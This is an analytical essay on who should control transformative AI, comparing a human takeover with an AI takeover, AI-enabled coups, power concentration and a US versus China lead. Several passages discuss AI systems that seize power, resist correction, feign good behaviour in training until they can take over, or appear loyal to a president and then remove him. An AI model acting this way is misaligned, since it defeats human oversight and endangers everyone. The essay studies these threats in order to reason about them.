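So far, A and B have stood for any two groups. Real groups have to win control of an AI before they can use it, and the qualities that help them win may make them bad rulers. Winners also face limits, such as courts that overrule them and soldiers who refuse orders. A harsh enough contest could produce the same kind of ruler whichever group won, and strong enough limits could stop even a bad ruler from doing much damage.

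### Who reaches the top

Suppose that 5% of the people competing for control are ruthless and would create a world worth 10, while the rest would create one worth 80. The next table shows how the results change as the contest favours ruthless people more. The last column gives the average difference in value between the worlds that the winners of two separate contests of the same kind would create.

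| Advantage of a ruthless competitor | Winners who are ruthless | Average value of the outcome | Average gap between two winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 77 | 7 |
| 10 times as likely to win | 34% | 56 | 32 |
| 100 times as likely to win | 84% | 21 | 19 |

Outcomes get worse as the contest for power gets harsher, but the possible winners differ most when decent and ruthless people both have a reasonable chance of winning. If nearly all winners are decent, or nearly all are ruthless, replacing one with another usually changes little. Changing the contest would then do more good than backing a particular competitor.

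Some evidence suggests that real contests favour such people. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020) compares 157 leaders who competed in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019, using personality ratings from more than 1,800 scholars. The 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin and Rodrigo Duterte, scored lower than the others on agreeableness and emotional stability, and higher on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. But the scholars already knew how these leaders behaved, and may have inferred nasty personalities from policies they disliked.

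People who want power may not be especially good at using it, either. In *How do you identify a good manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026) gave half of their laboratory teams the managers who most wanted the job and the other half managers chosen at random. The teams with eager managers performed 0.1 standard deviations worse. The difference is small, and skill at a laboratory task is weak evidence of how anyone would treat a conquered population.

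### A person who seizes power and an AI that does

Tom Davidson applies the same reasoning to AI in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself, and leans towards thinking the person would be worse. If he is right, u_i in the earlier formula would be lower than m for a group that seized power, so making its AI more obedient would do harm.

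Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution favored selfishness in people whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life still rewards its subtler forms. Developers, by contrast, reward AI models for being kind and honest, and can watch them far more closely than a society can watch its members.

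The average AI wouldn't seize power, and neither would the average person, so seizing power is evidence that an AI or person has worse values than average. An AI that seizes power may have worse values than a person who does, because AI values are harder to predict and so could be much further from the average.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that people's values are normally distributed with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and AI values are normally distributed with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 30. Any person or AI scoring below 30 would seize power. That includes 2.3% of people, who average 26, and 16% of AIs, which average 14. The average AI is 10 points better than the average person, but AIs that seize power are on average 12 points worse than people who do. If people's values varied as much as AI values, the people who seized power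 would average 12, slightly worse than the AIs.

Davidson thinks a single threshold is too simple, because someone can have good aims and still be willing to break the law for them. Whether people seize power depends more on their restraint than on their aims, where restraint means respect for law, property and other people's freedom. For an AI, restraint includes corrigibility, or willingness to let people correct it. An AI takeover would prove that training for restraint had failed, but training for good values might still have partly worked.

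A small extension of the example can show how much this matters. Suppose the same shares of people and AIs seize power, but they are now the ones with the least restraint. If r is the correlation between restraint and good values, the average values of those who seize power are

**average for the whole group − r × standard deviation × k**

where k is 2.37 for the bottom 2.3% of people and 1.53 for the bottom 16% of AIs.

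| Correlation between restraint and good values (r) | Person who seizes power | AI that seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 46 |

The correlation may also differ between people and AIs. Davidson suspects that the people most likely to seize power are self-obsessed and score high on the dark triad, which suggests a high r for people. He also thinks an AI might resist correction for reasons that have little to do with its other values, which suggests a lower r for AIs. If r is 1 for people and 0.3 for AIs, the person scores 26 and the AI 46. If those values are swapped, the person scores 43 and the AI 14. Much of the disagreement about Davidson's conclusion is in effect disagreement about these two correlations.

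People also have motives that an AI might lack. A ruler might torture enemies out of sadism or revenge, while an AI with strange goals would have no reason to, and developers will try to avoid training AI to enjoy cruelty. But some ambitious people behave badly only because it helps them gain power, and might behave better once their power was secure.

Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. A ruler of the world could make enormous mistakes, such as mishandling threats from a rival or failing to control a dangerous new technology. He expects any AI able to take over to be clever enough to avoid these mistakes. A human ruler could avoid them too by taking an AI's advice, so this argument applies mainly to rulers who are too proud or suspicious to listen.

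### Doubts about the comparison

Davidson's biggest doubt about the argument is whether future AI will be as kind as today's chatbots. Developers increasingly train models on automated tasks, such as writing software, where the reward depends on success. This could produce drives to make steady progress, use resources well and ignore anything the task doesn't require. An AI with those drives might fill the future with efficient activity of no value to anyone. Davidson suggests training a software-writing AI in a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers, and where evaluators sometimes check whether it treated them well.

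Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made a similar point in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Hubinger thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy, but expects training that rewards results to make alignment hard. The hacking incidents of 2026 partly support this worry, because an AI with the drives on Davidson's list might well pursue its tasks as recklessly as the models in those incidents did.

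Another commenter objected that good behaviour in training is almost no evidence of a very capable AI's values, because such an AI would behave well whatever it wanted, to earn rewards and stay safe until it could take over. In reply, someone asked what evidence there was that Claude would turn nasty if it believed it ruled the world. An AI that is kind in every situation anyone can test may simply be kind, but nobody can safely test what it would do with real power over everyone.

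Several commenters thought an AI was far more likely than a human dictator to cause human extinction, because few people want everyone dead and most human desires involve other people, even the desire to be feared. A dictator who keeps people alive also leaves some chance that a later generation will live better. Defenders of Davidson's view answered that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, so their restraint may not show what an all-powerful ruler would do. Such a ruler could replace human companions with more agreeable AIs and ask a superintelligence how to make the regime permanent.

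The two kinds of takeover may also happen together. In AXRP's *46* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson describes a president who gives an AI control of a robot army, believing it is loyal. If the AI only appears loyal, the president's coup succeeds and the AI then removes the president. Anyone planning a coup has to trust AI with weapons and can't easily ask other people to supervise it. The way an ambitious group takes power can therefore lower its a_i, and the outcome could be m even though a person started the takeover.

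### How much leaders have mattered

Bad values do less harm if something can stop the winner, whether a person or an AI, from acting on them. The best evidence on how much limits matter for human rulers comes from *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005), which measured whether economic growth changes when a country gets a new leader.

Simply comparing growth under different leaders would mix up cause and effect, since recessions help remove leaders. Jones and Olken therefore looked at leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these leaders, 77 died this way, and Jones and Olken had usable growth figures for 57.

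For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. If leaders made no difference, the changes would be about as large as the country's ordinary ups and downs. Jones and Olken calculated J, the ratio of the actual variance of these changes to the variance they would expect by chance. If successive leaders are no more alike than random ones, the size of the leader effect, θ, is given by

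**θ² = (J − 1)σ²/T**

where σ is the usual yearly variation in growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is 5 years. J was 1.31, so a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. A result this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time on one of their tests and 2% on the other.

The effect came from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats in the sample, J was 1.62, which implies an effect of 2.1 percentage points a year. If that lasted 20 years, the country would end up about 50% richer than it otherwise would have been. For the 22 democratic leaders, J was 1.00, the value expected by chance. Among autocrats, the effect was strong for the nine who ruled without political parties, but Jones and Olken found none for the 15 whose countries had parties.

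New leaders were not reliably better than the ones they replaced. Average growth hardly changed after the 57 deaths, because improvements in some countries offset declines in others. China was one of the countries that improved, with growth averaging 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards. Jones and Olken point out that democracy might have prevented Robert Mugabe's disastrous policies in Zimbabwe, but might also have held back Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China.

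They also tested the idea that power corrupts. If it did, growth should have improved most after the deaths of leaders who had ruled for a long time, but the length of a leader's rule did not predict the change in growth. This is only weak evidence against the idea, since a ruler can become crueller without slowing the economy.

#### What carries over to AI

The study supports the general point that the same difference between two leaders matters less when other people can obstruct both of them. If such limits kept three quarters of the difference between A's and B's plans from taking effect, a gap of 40 points would shrink to 10.

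But the study can't show how large the gap would be with AI. Every autocrat in it needed soldiers and officials, worried about foreign rivals and eventually died. A group with a superintelligent AI might have none of these problems, so its goals could matter much more. Growth is also a poor measure of how a group would treat people who had no way to resist. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after a leader's death, but wars are too rare for a sample this small to rule one out.

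The result for democracies also does not prove that their leaders make no difference. With only 22 deaths, the study could have missed a small effect. It could also have missed a larger one if the new leaders resembled the old ones, as a deputy from the same party often does.

Even where leaders matter, picking good ones is difficult. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much individual leaders contributed to economic growth and found that few of the estimates were statistically significant. So it is hard to tell which leaders were good for growth even after seeing the results, and anyone choosing among AI projects has to judge them beforehand.

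This uncertainty strengthens the case for limits. Suppose again that a decent ruler would create a world worth 80 and a ruthless one a world worth 10, but that checks, which stop some good plans as well as bad ones, would change these values to 60 and 50. The checks raise the expected value unless the chance of getting a decent ruler is above 67%. In the contest where ruthless people are ten times as likely to win, that chance is 66%, so ruling with or without checks is almost equally good. In the harshest contest it is 16%, and the checks raise the expected value from 21 to 52.

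### How AI could remove the limits

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to take control of a country. Coups have traditionally needed many people to cooperate. Davidson explains this with Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and avoid fighting one another. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone they have already won. They might capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or tell the generals in a meeting that everyone present has agreed. If nobody objects, each person assumes the others support the coup.

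A minority that succeeds in this way may still fail to govern. Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back. The soldiers belonged to the same society as everyone else, and the country couldn't function without its people's cooperation.

AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would get little help from them. If robots replaced the soldiers, whoever programmed the robots would decide whom they obeyed. Davidson thinks current law might allow a president to make them obey only the president, because the people who wrote it never considered a robot army. The president might not need to use force, since people might not protest if they knew the robots would clear the streets.

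If 10% of military robots were loyal to coup plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis, the 10% could take over unopposed. Programming military AI to refuse illegal orders is therefore only a partial defence. Some systems would also have to resist a coup, but an AI permitted to fight its own commanders could cause a disaster if it misunderstood the law or had bad goals.

AI could weaken civilian resistance in a similar way. A president who replaced officials with AI would no longer have to persuade them that each step was justified, and fewer people could leak plans or refuse to carry them out. Better AI would also help the president outmanoeuvre courts and opposition parties, especially if they had no AI as capable. These advantages matter most for executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on the office, as happened in Venezuela. Even without AI, executive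 coups are a more realistic danger in mature democracies than military coups, which are very rare there.

A company might also be able to seize power. Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own products, and suggests this is because the weapons needed soldiers, who were loyal to the state, and because no single company made all the weapons. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and the second obstacle would disappear if one company's AI designed and ran most of a country's weapons. The industry that supplies AI is already concentrated. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips in early 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

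These limits could weaken without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that ordinary people have influence partly because others need their work. Governments and companies can imprison workers but can't use their skills without their cooperation. If AI did all the work, most people would lose this source of influence. Hadshar imagines a country that still holds elections, where AI systems run by technology companies help to choose the candidates. The candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts. People are rich and fairly content, but a handful of owners decide foreign policy and what everyone sees in the news.

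Existing safeguards might be too slow. In an interview with Qureshi, who published an excerpt, Hadshar observes that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. A court that takes a year to hear a case can restrain a government that needs a year to carry out its plans, but it would be much less useful if the government's AI workforce could carry them out in a week.

### One leader, a committee, a company or several powers

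Giving control to a committee seems to make abuse less likely. Suppose each possible member has a 30% chance of being willing to seize power illegally. The next table compares a single leader with a committee of seven. In the last column, there is a 50% chance that the leader has filled the committee with followers who always vote as the leader does.

| Who must agree to the seizure | Members decide independently | Even chance that members follow the leader |
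|---|---|---|
| One leader | 30% | 30% |
| At least four of seven members | 13% | 21% |
| All seven members | 0.02% | 15% |

Requiring all seven members of the committee to agree makes abuse almost impossible if they think for themselves, but most of that protection disappears if the leader may have chosen them for their loyalty. It matters who appoints the members, whether the leader can dismiss them and whether they have their own sources of information. A committee that learns everything from the leader's AI may vote with the leader without intending to. The members also need a way to enforce a refusal, because a leader with sole access to the AI could otherwise ignore them.

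A company subject to the law faces stronger outside pressure. Courts can fine it, regulators can inspect it, and customers and employees can leave. These checks depend on the state being stronger than the company. Davidson mentions the "banana republic", a poor country in which an American fruit company arranged a coup to protect its business. A company with a large lead in AI might have a similar advantage over a rich country, particularly if the country's police and army used its products. A government can reduce this danger by buying from several suppliers, provided they don't secretly cooperate.

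Several balanced powers would offer the strongest protection, since each could resist any of the others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, doubts that such a balance will arise without deliberate effort. He told Rodriguez that large data centres offer such an advantage that one to five companies would probably lead, each running a million copies of one to three top AI models. About ten artificial minds would then decide almost everything. If developers learned to choose those minds' values, a few chief executives might make that choice.

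Kokotajlo would prefer everyone to vote on the AI systems' values. Power would then be more widely shared, even if only ten models existed. But the vote would need protection from the people who ran the data centres, because they could train the models differently or ignore the result. A large majority could also vote for values that harmed a small minority, so the system would need guaranteed rights.

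### Whether anyone should have such power

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom helps explain the earlier objection that taking over the world is illegitimate whatever the intention. For Pettit, a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could become cruel at any time. Everyone would be in a similar position under a benevolent group with an unbeatable AI.

This objection can change the comparison between A and B if they reach power by different routes. Suppose A's world scores 80 and B's scores 40, before counting how each group gained control. If A seized control and B received it through a fair public process, someone who deducts 50 points for an illegitimate seizure would lower A's score to 30 and should prefer B.

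The route to power also matters for a practical reason, which is that a group that no longer needs anyone else's approval escapes the pressure that keeps many selfish people reasonably well behaved. Groups that plan to seize power "for safety" may also use the same excuse to justify almost anything they do afterwards.

The opposing worry is that several powers will keep racing each other. They can restrain each other only if they are nearly equal in strength, but that is also when a race is most dangerous. Someone who expects many reckless projects might reasonably accept a single careful one, even without trusting its leaders completely.

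Which danger is greater depends on the figures. Suppose a single project's AI does what its controllers want with probability 0.9, and the resulting world is worth 80 if the project's ruler is decent and 10 if not. A world shared by several balanced powers is worth 55, but racing lowers the probability that their AI obeys them to 0.6. If a loss of control is worth 0, the single project is better when its chance of having a decent ruler is above 38%. If the balanced powers could agree to slow down and raise their AI's reliability to 0.85, that threshold would rise to 60%. The chance of a decent ruler would be above both thresholds in the contest where ruthless people were ten times as likely to win, and below both in the harshest contest.

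A joint project run by many countries might partly avoid both dangers, because its members wouldn't need to race one another and no single government could use the AI alone. It could also license its models to many companies on equal terms, so that its owners didn't get all the benefits. But it would still create one place from which somebody could control everything, and it would be legitimate only if the public consented to it. Winning that consent could take years, so the countries would have to start long before they knew they needed the project.

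## The argument applied to an American or a Chinese lead

People who argue about who should control transformative AI usually have the US and China in mind. The two countries are harder to compare than A and B because neither is a single controlling group and they are not equally capable.

### How far apart the two countries are

The US has much more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the US has acquired 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 10%, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the chips, but it relies more on weaker ones.

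*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of a campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. It uses satellite images of the rooftop cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out what was inside. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts three Chinese sites among the 60 or so largest. Those 60 account for only about 27% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the count could miss many smaller Chinese sites.

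China is unlikely to catch up soon using its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. China's growing electricity supply could help narrow the gap, as Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, but only if China has chips to power.

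Imports could narrow the gap in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in one year would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The gap therefore depends partly on US export policy, and partly on smuggling. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia.

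The best American and Chinese models are much closer together. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with those that companies keep to themselves. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index where the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An American model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights in November.

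These figures may understate the American lead. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put downloadable models 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they haven't released. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead at nine months after moves in November to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the training of Chinese models on American models' outputs. A reasonable range for the lead is three to nine months.

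A country with seven times the computing power can also run many more copies of a model. If AI does most AI research, the US could have seven times as many artificial researchers as China, and a lead of a few months could grow.

### What changes when one country is ahead

A participant in the 2025 online debate *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues that if the US will probably be first anyway, policymakers seldom face a choice between an American and a Chinese victory. In the participant's view, the usual choice is between a US lead of 6–12 months and one of 3–6 months.

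The race model shows what the extra months could be worth. Suppose, as before, that total safety would take 20 months and that China's enmity towards an American victory is 0.5. A three-month lead then lets the US adopt a safety level of 0.3, a six-month lead 0.6 and a nine-month lead 0.9. If an American world is worth 80 and a loss of control 0, going from three months to six raises the value of an American victory from 24 to 48. This calculation doesn't use the score for a Chinese world, but it does depend on China's fear of the US, because with an enmity of 1 a six-month lead would allow a safety level of only 0.3.

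However, an American company's closest rival is usually another American company. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis as of October. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, from three different American companies, all scored 53. Kimi scored 55 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. An American company that paused for three months would probably lose its place to another American company long before it lost it to China. The national lead therefore provides extra time only if the American companies slow down together.

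The lead may also never become decisive. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, doubts that either country will get far enough ahead to impose its values on the world, since Chinese companies have stayed only months behind at a fraction of the cost. Each country would then direct its own AI, and other countries would choose between the two countries' systems. Drexel fears they will buy cheap Chinese systems designed for surveillance and censorship, even if American ones are slightly better. On that view, a lead of a few months matters less than the price of the systems and what they are built to do.

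### Which country would stop a dangerous AI sooner

Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese politics, has offered a reason to think that China would be quicker to stop. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he discussed how the Communist Party's preoccupation with staying in power might make it wary of AI. An AI that nobody could control would threaten the party's rule, so the party would have a selfish reason to watch for one and shut it down. This argument is more convincing to people who believe that the party cares only about power.

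People who accept this argument point out that China already puts other aims ahead of speed. It turned down H200 chips after the US lifted its ban on selling them. Its government has publicised court rulings that protect workers replaced by AI, which gives companies less reason to buy AI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was about $286 billion in the US and $12 billion in China. Even with a high estimate of $56 billion for Chinese government funding, China's total was less than a quarter of US private investment.

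None of this shows that China would stop because of a dangerous test result. A government might refuse foreign chips because it wants a domestic industry that can win later, and it might protect jobs because it fears unrest. Low spending may mean its leaders don't expect AI to become very powerful soon, and they might then also fail to recognise the danger.

Willingness to stop is also only the last of several requirements. Someone has to notice that an AI is dangerous, the news has to reach a person with authority, and that person has to act. The next table uses invented figures for two countries with different weaknesses.

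| Country | Chance that someone notices | Chance that the news gets through | Chance that leaders stop the project | Chance of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 50% | 40% | 90% | 18% |
| US | 70% | 80% | 40% | 22% |

In this example, Chinese leaders are more than twice as willing to stop as American leaders, but China is slightly less likely to stop. If the chance of the news getting through in China rose to 60%, China would be the more likely of the two to stop, at 27%.

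The evidence on noticing the risks of AI favours the US. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant asks where to find China's equivalents of METR and of the British and American government institutes for testing AI, and whether any Chinese company has published a detailed plan for controlling superintelligence. Another replies that a 2024 Concordia AI report described a Chinese discussion of AI safety that sometimes extended to human extinction, though it was much less prominent than the American one. The difference exists partly because American companies have led the research, so it could shrink as Chinese companies catch up.

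A more specific worry is that training models to avoid politically sensitive subjects also teaches them to deceive. The evidence so far doesn't support this. In LieCraft, a game with hidden roles, Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver, followed by GPT-4o, and every Chinese model did worse. These models are old, and the Chinese models' lack of skill at a game is only weak reassurance about more capable ones.

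China's greater weakness may be in getting warnings to its senior leaders. During the Great Leap Forward, officials who wanted to please Mao reported harvests that didn't exist, and a famine followed. Similarly, an engineer at a Chinese AI company might tell an official about a dangerous model, and the official might hide the problem or order a superficial repair. An engineer in the US could then go to a newspaper, but one in China would have to find a private route to senior leaders who wanted to hear the warning, and might be punished for making it public. A participant in the debate objects that the top AI companies publish little in either country. That is a good reason not to trust what companies choose to reveal, but a worried employee would still have more options in the US.

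American leaders may hear the warning and do nothing. They are reluctant to interfere with private companies, and many in both parties want to beat China. Public distrust of AI could push them to act, but perhaps only after an accident.

Recent statements improve the outlook for both countries. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Shih's argument depends on the party understanding the danger, and the essay is evidence that some of its members do. But the essay is not binding, and a government might also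 publish one like it to get a rival to slow down.

The American commitments are more specific. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, under the White House accord. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord is voluntary, although California already requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Audits and incident reports make it more likely that someone notices a danger and that others hear about it, but they don't oblige anyone to stop.

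Even a very cautious Chinese government might have little time to be careful. Since the US is ahead, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, and the US would be trying hard to regain first place. With a lead of one month and an American enmity of 0.5, China could maintain a safety level of only 0.1. A Chinese lead might also mean that the state had merged its companies into a single project. That would end the race within China, but an American rival a month behind would still limit how careful China could be.

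On the present evidence, the US has a modest advantage in a_i, mostly because of its larger safety field and its lead. Shih's argument is a reason to doubt that the advantage would remain if China had equally good researchers and an equally long lead.

### What each country might do with an obedient AI

The strongest reason to prefer American control is that the US has better ways of discovering its mistakes. Concern for women, ethnic minorities and animals spread partly because people were free to argue for unpopular views. A party that ruled the world with a superintelligent adviser might avoid another famine and keep most people comfortable. It might even police them less, if it represses only because it fears losing power. But if its moral views were mistaken, nobody could replace them. The difference between American and Chinese control may therefore seem small to someone who judges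 the future by ordinary welfare, but huge to someone who judges it against the best achievable future.

Elections are another way to correct mistakes. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* expects American politics to change quickly if AI transforms ordinary people's incomes, much as China changed course after Mao. The participant thinks the US would have several chances to change direction before anything became permanent, while China might have none, and considers the police state in Xinjiang worse in scale and intensity than anything the US has done to its own citizens.

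People who are neither American nor Chinese might have some reason to prefer the US as well. It grants citizenship to nearly a million immigrants a year, while China grants it to almost nobody. Americans also give about 1.44% of national income to charity, compared with 0.03% in China, the lowest share among 24 large countries. These are weak clues about how either country would treat foreigners, because most foreigners will never immigrate and the two countries have very different economies and traditions of helping people.

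Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but has free elections and lively public debate. This suggests that any American advantage comes from institutions rather than culture, and so would last only as long as those institutions do.

The main difficulty with assuming that American control would be better is that an AI built in the US would obey whoever directed it. That person might be a president who no longer needed voters' support, or an unelected chief executive. If military robots would obey illegal orders and AI did most of the work, the checks on American leaders could weaken just when their power was greatest. Comparing an American lead with a Chinese one would then mean comparing two small groups of ambitious people.

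Drexel adds that technology doesn't automatically carry its makers' values. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China turned it into a powerful system of surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies. The US has no democratic counterpart to China's rule on "core socialist values", and Drexel thinks American AI may weaken democracy through deepfakes and political manipulation. The PowerBench results described earlier fit this view, since American models didn't favour the US when people asked them for help gaining power.

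Both states have also harmed outsiders. The US invaded Iraq and has imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court. China took control of Tibet by force and threatens to do the same to Taiwan. In a Gallup poll, more people around the world disapproved of each country's leadership than approved of it. A foreigner could reasonably prefer American control and still expect to do badly under it.

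Participants in the debate also disagree about which country would share the wealth from AI more fairly. One expects it to be China, because American productivity gains have gone largely to the very rich. Another replies that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers spending on industry to helping households, though he has also campaigned against inequality. Enormous wealth could change both countries' policies, so their present budgets are a poor guide to how they would share it.

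Differences among leaders within each country may be larger than the average difference between the countries. Suppose that American leaders would create worlds worth 60 on average and Chinese leaders worlds worth 50. If the scores in each country are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, a random Chinese leader would be better than a random American one only 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 25, the figure would be 39%. Mao and Deng Xiaoping both led the Chinese Communist Party, but their rule had very different results.

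### A survey about eternal punishment

A ruler who wanted to make enemies suffer forever could create a future far worse than extinction. Clare Harris and a co-author surveyed people in several countries and found that about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with about 10–14% of Americans. These results point the other way from a suggestion made in the debates about the two countries, that the danger is greater in the West because more people there believe in hell.

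The questions included whether respondents would create a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and whether someone should create hell if it didn't exist. To count in the main measure, respondents who agreed also had to choose "Forever" from 11 possible durations and say that at least 1% of people deserved the punishment. Many more people agreed with the individual statements, especially in China and other non-Western countries.

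The researchers began with 2,980 people and kept 1,084, removing those who failed two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave impossible birth years or gave percentages that were far from adding up. A critic had noticed a table based on nearly the whole sample, in which a quarter of Chinese respondents thought that at least 58% of people deserved unbearable pain forever. After filtering, a quarter of the remaining Chinese respondents thought that at least 10% did.

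The critic inferred from this large drop that Chinese respondents had been less careful, so even those who passed the filters might be less reliable than the Americans. Harris replied that people who answered at random would rarely meet all the conditions, and that the main results stayed much the same without the attention checks.

Some arithmetic supports Harris. A person who agreed with the first statement half the time and picked a duration at random would count as a consistent endorser less than 5% of the time. Random answers would therefore lower both countries' figures, and more careless answering in China would hide part of the difference. But careless answers aren't always random, and because "Forever" was the last option, somebody who agreed with everything and always picked the last answer could easily count as one too. The statements may also sound harsher or milder in translation.

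Even if the figures are right, they make little difference to which country should win. If each country's ruler were a random citizen, replacing an American ruler with a Chinese one would raise the chance that the ruler holds this view by 2 to 9 percentage points. At least one American in ten would hold it too. Rulers aren't random citizens, and people answer surveys more casually than they would act. The more useful lesson is that no country's AI should be able to carry out such a wish.

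### The state, the government and the project

Much of the disagreement about the two countries comes from people meaning different things by "the US" and "China". Some mean the state, the institutions that outlast any leader, such as courts, laws and the army. Others mean the present government, the people now in office. Still others mean the AI project, which is run by executives and researchers, who may share neither the government's aims nor the state's ideals. The scores below are invented, but they follow the arguments so far.

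| Who directs the AI | American score | Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state, through its laws and institutions | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| The present government | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| The people running the project | 60 | 55 | 5 |

The US advantage is clearest if its institutions stay in charge, because courts and voters can then overrule whoever misuses the AI. In China the party stands above the courts, so the state and the government are much less distinct.

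If the present government takes control permanently, the comparison is between particular leaders, and someone who thinks badly of Donald Trump might not much prefer him to Xi Jinping. That person might think the next American government will probably be better, which is a reason to want transformative AI to arrive after Trump's term ends in January 2029. Racing would make it arrive sooner. Others doubt that a new president would help foreigners much, because American foreign policy often changes little between administrations.

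Nationality matters least if the project's leaders are in charge. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* admires Sam Altman's support for a universal basic income and Dario Amodei's hopes of curing disease, and sees nothing similar from DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. Those are stated goals, and OpenAI's record shows how much stated goals can change. Executives might also lose control to their government before the AI became powerful enough for their aims to matter. Few people expect the US government to leave a company in sole charge of something it considers more important than the atomic bomb.

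A forecast has to allow for all these possibilities. Suppose that in both countries there is a 30% chance that the state's institutions end up directing the AI, a 50% chance that the present government does and a 20% chance that the project's leaders do. The American score is then 61 and the Chinese score 43. The gap of 18 points is less than half the 40-point gap found by comparing American ideals with the Chinese state.

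### Whether a preference justifies racing

Preferring an American victory doesn't by itself justify racing to secure one. The earlier break-even calculation started with even odds. Suppose instead that the US already has an 85% chance of winning, that racing would raise this to 95%, and that AI is 90% reliable if nobody races. The next table shows how much racing could lower the winning AI's reliability before racing did more harm than good.

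| American world | Chinese world | Lowest acceptable reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 43 | 87.3% |
| 80 | 40 | 85.4% |
| 80 | 0 | 80.5% |

Using the forecast scores, racing is a mistake if it lowers reliability by even three percentage points. If it lowers reliability by ten points, racing is a mistake even for someone who thinks a world in which China won would be worthless. A bigger lead weakens the case for racing because racing can then add less to the chance of winning. People who say that the US is far ahead and must also go as fast as possible need another argument, such as that China is about to catch up suddenly.

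The country that is behind has slightly more reason to risk racing. A Chinese official who scored a Chinese world at 80 and an American one at 40 might raise China's chance of winning from 15% to 25% by racing. The lowest reliability the official could accept would then be 82.8%, compared with 85.4% for an American with the opposite scores. The official may be just as sincere as the American, and an American who publicly says that values justify racing gives China the same excuse.

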